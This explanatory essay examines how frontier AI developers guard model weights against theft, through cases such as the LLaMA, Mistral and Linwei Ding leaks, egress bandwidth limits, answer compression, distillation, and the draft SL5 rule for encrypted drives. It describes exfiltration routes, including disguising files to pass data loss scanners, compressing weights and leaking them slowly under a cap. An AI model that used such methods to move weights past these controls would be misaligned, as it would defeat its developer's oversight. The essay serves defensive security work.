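Anthropic lets its machines run only approved software. Before a program starts, the computer checks it against a list, typically by comparing digital fingerprints, and runs it only if it is listed. Anthropic said that this, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Such a list is hard to apply strictly to researchers, who write new programs every day. If the list includes Python, the language most of them use, it may in effect allow any Python script.

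Hardware login keys protect against phishing. The key signs a random number from the website together with the site's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real one. But the key offers no protection after the employee has logged in, when malicious software can still steal the session token. Anthropic therefore also made sessions time out and checked the condition of each device.

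A company can stop people from copying files to memory sticks and portable drives by setting its laptops to reject storage devices but accept keyboards and screens. HMRC did much the same across its network after losing the discs. This block closes a fast route for taking weights. At a gigabyte a second, copying the 397 GB version of Qwen3.8 to a portable drive could take under seven minutes. The block doesn't stop a laptop from sending files over Wi-Fi.

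The most thorough control is to keep the file off the laptop. The employee works on a computer in the data centre, and the laptop receives only a picture of that computer's screen. This was the preferred arrangement for personal data under the British rules of 2008. The company also has to disable file transfer and copy-and-paste between the two machines, or the employee can drag the file across.

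An employee could still photograph the screen. A trillion-parameter model takes up 200 GB by RAND's rule of thumb. If each photograph captured 10,000 characters of hexadecimal, or 5,000 bytes, copying the model would take 40 million photographs, or 15 months at one a second, day and night. A program that displayed the data as a dense pattern of dots could make this far quicker, so the company also has to control what software runs on the remote computer and how much data the screen connection can carry.

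### Why disk encryption is not enough

Disk encryption was the most successful of the old rules for laptops, but it protects against fewer of the threats to weights. When the user logs in, the laptop unlocks the disk key and keeps it in memory. The operating system then decrypts files for any program running with the user's permissions, because otherwise the user could not open their own files.

| What happens | Does disk encryption protect the files? | What else helps |
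|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a laptop that is switched off | Yes, if the password is hard to guess | Cancelling the laptop's access to company systems |
| A thief grabs a laptop while the user is logged in | No | Automatic locking and short sessions |
| A malicious program runs in the user's account | No | Approved software only |
| The user copies the files on purpose | No | Blocked ports, or keeping the files off the laptop |
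| A fake website captures the user's password | No, because the attacker never needs the disk | A hardware login key |

British departments mostly worried about losing devices, and someone who finds a laptop on a train is usually in the position described in the first row. A developer of secret weights has to worry more about deliberate attackers, who will look for a laptop that somebody has already unlocked.

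### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

Staff at a partner's data centre may also be able to access the weights. By November 2025, Amazon and Google were running Claude in their data centres, and Microsoft had just agreed to do so. That month a critic argued publicly that such access put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The standard Anthropic had adopted in May required it to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

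According to the critic, a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights. The team could change the access logs or divert a new server's traffic, then read the weights from the memory of a running machine. The critic cited Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs as a sign that ordinary data centres could not yet resist someone with unlimited access to the hardware. The critic did not think a theft likely, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. The critic mainly wanted written commitments to be kept as worded.

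Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions, but could not discuss particular partners. A second employee said the critic's scenario fell outside the policy because the standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with access to systems that process weights. On this reading, a cloud company's staff could count as insiders.

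The critic objected that the standard referred to "internal employees", which an Amazon executive is not. The critic estimated that counting everyone at the partners who could reach the machines would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promised protection, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The second employee replied that they had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the text referred to access to systems. They doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorisation. They had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against everyone else at the partners, including staff who could physically touch the machines, but they were not familiar with all the details. They promised to press for clearer wording.

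The critic had the better argument about the text. The employee's narrower definition also weakened the original defence, because it no longer excluded an executive with no authorisation to use the weights. Whether Anthropic met its standard then depends on whether the partners' machines would stop such an executive, which outsiders cannot check. Another participant argued that Amazon's servers give its own staff no way to reach customers' data. That is a strong defence against an employee at a keyboard, but not necessarily against one who tampers with the hardware.

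A custody rule could have prevented much of this argument by stating, for each site, who counts as an insider and who is responsible for them. HMRC had a similar gap in 2007, when three of its units disagreed about who owned the child benefit scan.

### LLaMA and the Mistral model

The two best-known leaks of language model weights happened after the developers had given copies to outsiders, and neither started with a break-in at the developer.

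Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial research only. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta approved applications case by case. Within days, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file with each other. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 16 bits each, so a home internet connection was enough to copy it.

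Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, so it is unclear whether the leaker was a genuine researcher or someone who had obtained a copy under false pretences. Meta asked websites to take the files down, and at least one copy disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. The takedowns did little to reduce the supply, because everyone who had downloaded the model could pass it on.

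In *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems. This last question mattered most for custody, because a researcher who only wanted to test LLaMA's answers did not need the file. The senators accepted that having the full model allows research that a closed service does not. Meta could have approved fewer people for that kind of research, since the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, as it does with the number of employees who have access.

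The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4 on one test. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the leaker was an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He described it as an old model that the company had distributed "quite openly". He apparently did not demand its removal, and left a comment suggesting the poster might credit Mistral.

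The customer's employee made an unapproved copy, as PA Consulting's employee had done with the prisoners' records. The same rule would have mattered here, one requiring the customer's machines to block copies that the supplier had not approved.

The leaked Mistral copy carried a watermark. A developer can make one by changing some of the weights too slightly to affect the model's answers, using a different pattern for each recipient. The pattern then identifies which copy leaked. Mensch did not explain whether Mistral traced the leak this way. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA copy also contained a code unique to the leaker, but this is less certain because Meta did not publicly confirm it. Marking copies takes little effort, extends custody to copies held by outsiders, and may deter people who know about it. It cannot recover a leaked copy, and a thief with two marked copies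 can compare them to find where they differ.

An earlier leak may have been closer to a theft from the developer itself. Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing and image service NovelAI, complained to GitHub that it had twice found the same user distributing its "model and development code". RAND's count covers the most capable AI models of any kind, and NovelAI's leaked image-generating checkpoints were not among them.

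All of these leaks became known because somebody put the files on the internet. A spy or a rival company would have good reason to keep a stolen copy secret. If each such theft had a hypothetical one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that five thefts had all stayed secret would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Two public leaks through outsiders are therefore not enough to establish that outsiders are the main risk, or how often weights are stolen.

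Companies can also keep quiet about breaches they do detect. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) describes an intrusion into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, which learned of it from the New York Times the following year. The intruder took details of how the company's products worked but reportedly did not get any training data or algorithms.

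### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

In the best-documented theft by an employee of an AI developer, the employee took documents, not model weights. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where it trains and runs large models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the data centres' chips and software. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year copying some of it to a personal Google Cloud account.

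The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the method alleged in the first indictment. Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes, a note-taking program, on his company MacBook, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The PDFs got past Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. The indictment also alleges that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

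Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, the figure in the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The evidence at trial covered over 2,000 pages. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, also from the department, lists designs for Google's chips and network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but no model weights. While taking the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

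A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He was reportedly appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

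The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This makes the case more worrying, because the theft went on for about a year at a company that Thiergart says most people regard as a leader in security.

Disk encryption and a hardware login key would not have stopped Ding, who was the laptop's authorised user. An approved-software list would not have helped either if it included Apple Notes. Blocking removable media would not have stopped him because he took the documents out over the network. The most useful rule would have been to separate permission to read from permission to copy. Google could have shown him the most sensitive files on a remote screen with copying switched off, and blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts. Blocking those uploads is harder for a company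 whose staff may have personal accounts on the same cloud service it uses for work.

His method would not work well for weights. Even at a megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 GB, a hundredth of the 200 GB in the example above, and nobody can paste a trillion numbers into a note-taking program. A thief could still change a file's form so that a scanner doesn't recognise it, as he did. Compressing or encrypting a weight file does this in one step, so a developer also has to watch how much data leaves.

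### Breaches reported in 2026

In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP took 450 repositories, or project folders, from Mistral and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and training data among the stolen material, but no weights. Mistral confirmed a breach, linked it to a contaminated software development kit, and said its core systems were unaffected. This type of attack can get around an approved-software list because the harmful code arrives inside a program the company has already approved.

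Another 2026 incident involved a model whose weights, as far as is known, were not taken. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos, which it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, to selected partners. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's login and information from a leak at another company. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*.

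A hardware key alone might not have stopped this, since the person with the login was apparently a willing member of the group. Anthropic could have limited the contractor's login to particular devices and tasks. The group had only a login, which Anthropic could cancel, whereas Meta could not take back the copies of LLaMA that people had downloaded.

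## File size, network copying and limits on outgoing traffic

The Discord group that used Claude Mythos without permission needed only a login. To take the model's weights, they would have had to move a file that is probably terabytes in size. One objection to comparing weights with HMRC's discs is therefore that such a large file could hardly be lost in the post. Whether the objection holds depends on whether a thief carries the file out on a drive or sends it over a network.

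### What fits on one drive or tape

A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 2 TB, which would fill about 2,900 of the 700 MB discs that HMRC used. Without their cases, the discs would make a stack 3.4 metres high.

Portable media now hold far more. ChannelNews' *Samsung Doubles Portable SSD Speeds With New P Series* (2026) describes pocket-sized drives that hold 1 to 8 TB. The faster model writes up to 3,800 megabytes a second, so it could store a 2 TB file in about nine minutes if the computer supplied the data quickly enough. The LTO Program's *LTO-10® TECHNOLOGY* lists tape cartridges of 30 and 40 TB in a format that many companies use for backups. A 40 TB cartridge can hold 20 copies of the 2 TB file, or two of the 14 TB training checkpoints.

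The weight file takes up a quarter of one 8 TB drive, so relative to the media of its time it is smaller than the child benefit database, which needed two discs. Even a model several times larger would fit on a few drives in a coat pocket. Because size does not stop anyone from carrying a copy away, the old rules about who may write to removable media apply to weights with little change.

### How long a network transfer takes

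The time needed to send a file over a network follows from its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = (size in bytes × 8) / (speed in bits per second)

A 2 TB file is 16 trillion bits. The table also gives times for 200 GB, the effective size of the same model by RAND's rule of thumb.

| Speed of the connection | 2 TB | 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
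| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 185 days |

Large data centres have connections much faster than 10 gigabits a second, so a thief who could use one freely would need only minutes to copy the weights. At the slowest rate in the table, the model might be out of date before the transfer finished. These times are upper bounds because a thief could compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking them by a factor of 16 to 100.

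Large file size can give model weights a lot of protection against copying over a network if the developer limits the speed of its outgoing connection. It gives little protection against copying to removable media, because the developer cannot control the capacity of other people's drives.

### How egress limits work

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a secure system over the network in a given period. If the cap is 10 GB a day, a thief can take at most 10 GB a day over that connection, even with full control of every computer behind it. The limit does not depend on recognising the stolen file, so converting it to another format, as Linwei Ding did with his notes, would help a thief only if it made the file smaller.

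*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) sets out the idea for AI data centres. Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits would be a fairly cheap way to ensure that attackers could not get the weights without defeating the building's physical security, for example by walking out with a memory stick. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that upload limits and compressed outputs would be a useful defence, but without such strong guarantees. These are one person's guesses, made before any leading developer had described using the method.

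In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. At that stage the controls served partly to detect unusual bandwidth use, which could indicate that someone was taking the weights, so that security systems could block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. The announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would have taken.

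Anthropic also found that it had to trace how data was leaving its internal systems before it could limit the flow, and that this tracing improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. HMRC's ban on unencrypted bulk transfers had similarly revealed previously unknown transfers.

The longer a developer would take to notice a theft, the lower the limit needs to be. HMRC took 21 days to report its loss. In that time, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 2 TB file more than 1,000 times. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could copy only about 11 per cent of the file, but a thief who first reduced the model to 200 GB could copy all of it in about 19 days.

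The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks each confined to a single building, with hardware that caps the flow of data out of them. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to change a limit set in software, but cannot make a slow physical link carry more data, so the cap is meant to hold even if nobody detects the attempt to copy the weights. The draft also includes other measures, such as a running account of the bandwidth used and monitoring for data hidden inside ordinary messages.

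The draft does not specify how many bits per second the hardware should allow, and lists the thresholds among its open questions. Developers would choose a figure to suit the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

### When the answers are as large as the model

A developer cannot set the limit below the amount of data that legitimately has to leave. The draft therefore assumes that models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where they are not. A model used by the public may well not meet this condition.

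Suppose a service sends its users a trillion tokens a day. A token averages about four characters of English, or four bytes, so the service sends out 4 TB a day, twice the size of the 2 TB model that produces it. This is an average of 370 megabits a second, and the limit would have to be higher still to cope with busy hours. The time a theft takes is then:

days needed = model size / (daily limit × share of the limit the thief can use)

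A thief using the whole 4 TB allowance would need half a day to send out the full file. Using only 1 per cent of the allowance, it would take 50 days, or five days for a 200 GB version.

Real services seem to be in this range, though the public estimates are rough. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, put OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day and the size of a frontier model at about 1 TB, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need about one day to copy the model out. The output figure is based on another service's trillion tokens a day, which the calculation counts as 500 GB. At the stated two bytes per token, they come to 2 TB, and correcting this raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB a day. The calculation also assumes that half of all tokens are output. A commenter on the post thought a tenth was more plausible, which would lower the corrected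 figure to 0.8 TB. Working mainly from Google's traffic, the commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data centre, and 1 to 10 TB for the size of a model.

Another commenter objected that nobody could use the whole allowance for a day, because every customer's request would fail and the company would notice. This is a good reason not to treat the worst case as a forecast. In practice, the amount a thief could copy depends on how much spare capacity the developer leaves for busy periods and how long the thief can use it before someone investigates. The worst case is still useful to a security team because it holds even if monitoring fails completely.

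A model that only the developer's own staff use is much easier to protect. To make the theft of a 200 GB version take two years, by which time better models will probably be available, the developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 25 kilobits a second, roughly half the speed of a late-1990s telephone modem. That would still allow 274 MB, or 68 million tokens, a day, enough for each of 500 researchers to receive about 100,000 words, the length of a novel.

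Programs that use the model's output can process far more text than people can read. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting the systems that need the most data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. A developer can also remove the model's written reasoning before sending an answer, or send summaries of results. The protected model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

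The draft's main example is a developer close to automating its own AI research. The draft argues that a model's value would then come increasingly from internal research rather than from customers. If so, the models most worth stealing would also be the easiest to protect with a strict limit on outgoing traffic. A developer that sells access to its best model, as the leading companies do now, cannot rely on such a limit being easy to impose.

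RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to run models at SL5, with hardware links that carry data in only one direction. The report argues that developers could build them with existing technology, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections and fixed software make the design unsuitable for most other uses.

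Egress limits also do little to protect small files. Rinberg considers a team that runs a public model with a private add-on file from fine-tuning. A 100 MB add-on could leave in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 GB a day. The secret part of the model is smaller than the team's daily output, so the draft's condition fails even though few people use the system.

### Making the answers smaller

A busy service could tighten its limit if its answers took up less space. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how far a developer could compress answers. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. Their approach relies on text being much easier to predict than weights, so compression shrinks legitimate traffic more than it shrinks stolen weights.

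The first step is to send each token as a number. The vocabulary they used has 100,277 tokens, so each number takes about 16.6 bits, or roughly two bytes, which is half the space of plain text. Arithmetic coding then reduces this further:

1. A small public model inside the secure area estimates how likely each possible next token is.
2. The encoder gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one with an even chance takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand token takes about ten.
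3. Outside the secure area, an identical copy of the small model makes the same predictions and uses them to turn the codes back into text.

The copy of the small model outside reveals nothing secret, because anyone can download that model. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, this method reduced the text to 0.18 of the size it would have if stored as token numbers. The researchers then grouped the conversations by topic and fine-tuned versions of the small model for ten of the topics. With the right version for each topic, the ratio fell to 0.09, or about 1.5 bits per token. Choosing the version automatically from the user's question gave a ratio of 0.10. In each case, the user receives exactly the text the large model wrote.

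Shortening the text before compressing it reduced the size further. When Anthropic's large model, Claude Opus, was asked to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the compressed rewrites were 3.4% to 3.9% of the original size. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but they were harder to predict and so compressed less well, which cancelled out some of the saving.

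In the most extreme method, the large model sends only yes-or-no answers. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, attempts a problem, asks ten questions about its own solution and revises it using the answers. The secure side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave.

The table below applies the measured ratios to a service with a trillion tokens a day. The last column assumes that the thief can use the whole limit and that the limit equals the average traffic.

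| How the answers leave | Ratio to token numbers | Traffic a day | Time to take 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | About 2 | 4 TB | 12 hours |
| Token numbers | 1 | 2.1 TB | 23 hours |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.18 | 370 GB | 5 days |
| The same, adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 190 GB | 11 days |
| Brief rewrite, then coding | 0.034 to 0.039 | 71 to 81 GB | 25 to 28 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 1.2 to 7.7 GB | 260 days to 4.4 years |

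The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured the first two coding ratios on ordinary conversations and the others on sets of test problems. Still, going from 12 hours to 11 days without changing a word of the answers is a large improvement, and it gives a security team time to investigate an alarm over a weekend.

The figures for ten answers are much less solid. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones after ten answers from Opus. But in a control test, Haiku answered its own questions, with no information from Opus, and did nearly as well. It solved 19 per cent of the school maths problems alone, against 23 per cent with Opus's help. On programming tasks it solved 36 per cent alone and 38 per cent with help, and on one set of competition maths problems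 it did better alone. The 72 per cent result comes from only 12 problems, of which Haiku solved 67 per cent alone.

Most of the improvement therefore came from letting Haiku check its work. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it could not do in a real service. When Opus asked the questions as well as answering them, Haiku recovered 52 per cent of the programming problems, so better questions might make the method more useful. Asking 100 questions instead of ten gave only small and inconsistent gains. Rinberg wrote that the method was not ready for production.

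Even the exact methods have practical problems. Both copies of the small model have to produce identical predictions, but different chips or the same chip under a different load can round numbers differently. Each prediction depends on the tokens before it, so one mismatch can turn the rest of an answer into nonsense. The developer also has to run an extra model at both ends for every answer, which takes computing power.

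Rewriting creates a different kind of risk, because the user gets a reconstruction of what the large model wrote and may not realise it. If a medical answer lost a qualification this way, it could do harm without anyone noticing. The researchers tested both methods, rewriting and the ten questions, on maths, science and programming problems, which have right or wrong answers, but not on advice or creative writing. They also warn that someone with access to a model could use the same techniques to extract more confidential information per bit sent.

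They suggest combining the methods in layers. The most capable model would sit behind the strictest limit and send only short replies to a weaker model, which would write the full answers for users. This makes sense if losing a weaker model is less dangerous. They acknowledge that it may bring no benefit if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous.

### What a limit does not cover

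A limit on outgoing traffic protects only the connections it applies to. It has no effect on a drive that someone carries out of the building, or on a separate fast link that the developer uses to send weights to a partner. Developers legitimately need to move weights between sites, so an exception for such transfers could become the easiest way to get weights out. The SL5 draft avoids the exception by having developers send anything over the limit on encrypted drives.

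If the limit is too high, a thief can also steal the model by taking a small amount each day, which may look like an ordinary customer's traffic. The limit then determines only how long the theft takes. The developer therefore needs to track total outgoing traffic over months as well as sudden peaks, and to base the limit on the size of the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

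Encryption keys are too small for any limit on outgoing traffic to stop. At 100 kilobits a second, a 32-byte key takes less than 3 milliseconds to send.

### Distillation

A competitor can also imitate a model without having its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model, but it can break the terms of service of the company that runs the original.

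In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Some requests went through resellers that hid their origin, and some came from premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared.

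Ten billion tokens at four bytes each come to only 40 GB, which is 1 per cent of one day's traffic for the service in the example above. An egress limit cannot stop these tokens from leaving, because they are answers that the limit has to let through. A register of copies would not help either, since no copy of the weights has moved.

The agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, Kimi K3, which anyone can now download as a 1.56 TB file, gained some of its ability from Claude Fable 5 even though Claude's weights were not transferred.

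The nearest equivalent in the older rules is aggregation, because individually harmless answers become valuable when collected. A running total for each customer is the obvious control, but the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and providers to avoid detection at any single point. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise developers to compare information with one another and with cloud companies. They also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more heavily than expected for their price.

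They also recommend that a developer who suspects distillation subtly alter the model's answers to make the collected data less useful. This could harm honest customers. A company that uses a model heavily for legitimate reasons might look suspicious and get worse answers without knowing why.

A copier needs continued access to new models to keep a distilled one up to date. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not last as developers became better at detecting distillation. The agencies' account five months later gives little sign that detection had stopped the practice, which they described as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

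Removing a model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the secure area helps with both problems. It saves bandwidth, which is why Thiergart and colleagues suggest it, and it also withholds some of the most useful training material. The agencies list extracting this reasoning among the more advanced tactics. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues counts a model's outputs, along with its weights, among the assets that a developer has to protect.

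### Methods that fit in a conversation

Knowledge of how to build a model can be smaller still. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these need tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the project's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report concludes that such knowledge has no natural "size defense".

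Ding's documents would fill about 2 GB on a generous estimate. A 1-megabit-per-second connection would transfer them in under five hours, but would take 185 days to transfer a 2 TB weight file. A limit on outgoing traffic strict enough to protect the weights could therefore have let all of his documents through within a working day.

Stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model to a company that has the chips and staff to use them. The RAND report estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use a good training technique on every new model, not just the one that was stolen. But some techniques stay valuable for only a few weeks because other researchers discover them independently. Someone who steals the weights can also infer some of the methods behind them.

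RAND's researchers identified 44 ways methods could leak. The experts they consulted considered human sources a highly feasible route for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. An employee can talk too freely about methods at a conference without breaking any rule about drives or networks, or take much of that knowledge to a competitor without copying anything. An HMRC official could not have taken the child benefit database this way, because it was too large to memorise.

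RAND's main proposed defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know a complete method and fewer documents contain one. This resembles the 2008 rule that a copy should contain only the data needed for the job, but it is harder to apply to researchers, who often get ideas from one another's work. The report's two highest levels of protection include isolated workplaces and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock a file in one building and still let its staff talk to people outside.

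## Carrying weights on encrypted drives between secure sites

A limit on outgoing traffic slows the developer as much as it slows a thief. At 25 kilobits a second, a thief would need two years to send out a 200 GB version of a model, and the developer would need 20 years to send the full 2 TB file to another of its own sites. A developer with a limit this strict and more than one data centre has to carry its weights on drives.

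### The rule in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues make this a rule in their draft standard. They propose that developers keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The network can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. Weight enclaves within the network hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including those that train and run the model.

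Each enclave must be in a single building. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit must be made on encrypted physical media. A researcher in a San Francisco office could therefore query the model over the network, but the developer could move the weights to a second data centre only on an encrypted drive.

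The draft has no legal force. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, incubated in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also from the institute, lists AI company decision-makers, chip providers, data centre operators and security researchers among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements list the heads of security at OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement.

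The March 2026 text is version 0.1, and its authors expect to revise it significantly. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, which probably explains why it specifies where the enclaves must be but gives almost no detail about the drives carried between them.

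### The speed of a drive on the road

A drive can be compared with a network by its effective speed, which is the amount of data it carries divided by the journey time. A 2 TB file is 16 trillion bits and a 12-hour journey lasts 43,200 seconds, so the drive averages about 370 megabits a second. A connection of 1 megabit a second would take 185 days to send the same file. Carrying more data on the same journey raises the effective speed, since the journey takes no longer.

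| What travels for 12 hours | Data | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|
| One finished weight file | 2 TB | 370 megabits a second |
| One full portable drive | 8 TB | 1.5 gigabits a second |
| One training checkpoint, on two drives | 14 TB | 2.6 gigabits a second |
| One full tape cartridge | 40 TB | 7.4 gigabits a second |

Staff also have to write, check and unload the drive. If this adds four hours to the 2 TB transfer, the average speed falls to about 280 megabits a second, which is still fast enough to deliver a finished model.

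Suppose a developer trains a model in one enclave, runs it in five others and releases a new version every month. The developer needs to make 60 deliveries a year. Once a drive arrives, the servers in that enclave can copy the weights among themselves without another delivery. People can easily approve and record 60 drives, but they could not approve each of the thousands of copies that serving software makes. The old custody rules therefore suit these drives much better than the copies in a server's memory.

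### Training across several sites

Training is much harder to fit around a courier's timetable. When two sites train one model together, each works on different examples and calculates a correction, called a gradient, for every weight. The sites normally combine their corrections after each step so that both continue from the same weights.

For a trillion-parameter model with two bytes per correction, each site sends and receives 2 TB per exchange. If a step takes 20 seconds, an illustrative figure, the connection has to carry 800 gigabits a second each way. With drives arriving once a day, each site would take 4,320 steps without the other's corrections. By then the two copies would have diverged, and combining them might not produce a good model.

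Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training spread over several sites "may prove infeasible" under their rule, or may need methods very different from today's. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients on physical media. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make alone, so this kind of training probably tolerates infrequent exchanges better than most. The draft includes no experiment testing this.

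Daily exchanges would also increase the chance of losing a drive. Two sites that each send the other a drive every day make 730 deliveries a year. If one delivery in a thousand went missing, again an invented figure, the chance of losing at least one drive in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁷³⁰, or about 52 per cent. With 60 deliveries it would be about 6 per cent. Poynter had the same worry about the number of transfers at HMRC.

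Losing a drive of gradients would be less serious than losing the weights, because gradients alone do not make a working model. They would be most useful to a thief who already had an older copy of the weights and wanted to bring it closer to the current version.

A developer can avoid carrying weights between sites by training in one building, if it can find enough electricity and space there. The rule would be expensive for companies that already train across several sites. A sceptic with experience of formal security work has argued that nobody will adopt isolation this strict, but did not dispute that stopping the most capable states would take such measures. The draft cannot settle whether a company under commercial pressure would accept them.

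### Whether encrypted links could replace the drives

The draft already relies on encrypted links for other traffic between buildings. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link, even with several such devices, can be secure enough to protect weights from the most capable states. They ask for evidence, and for ideas about distributed training if no link is secure enough.

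The case for allowing network links is that a 256-bit key that protects a file on a drive in a van also protects it when it is sent over a cable. Trusting the encryption in one place but not the other requires a further reason.

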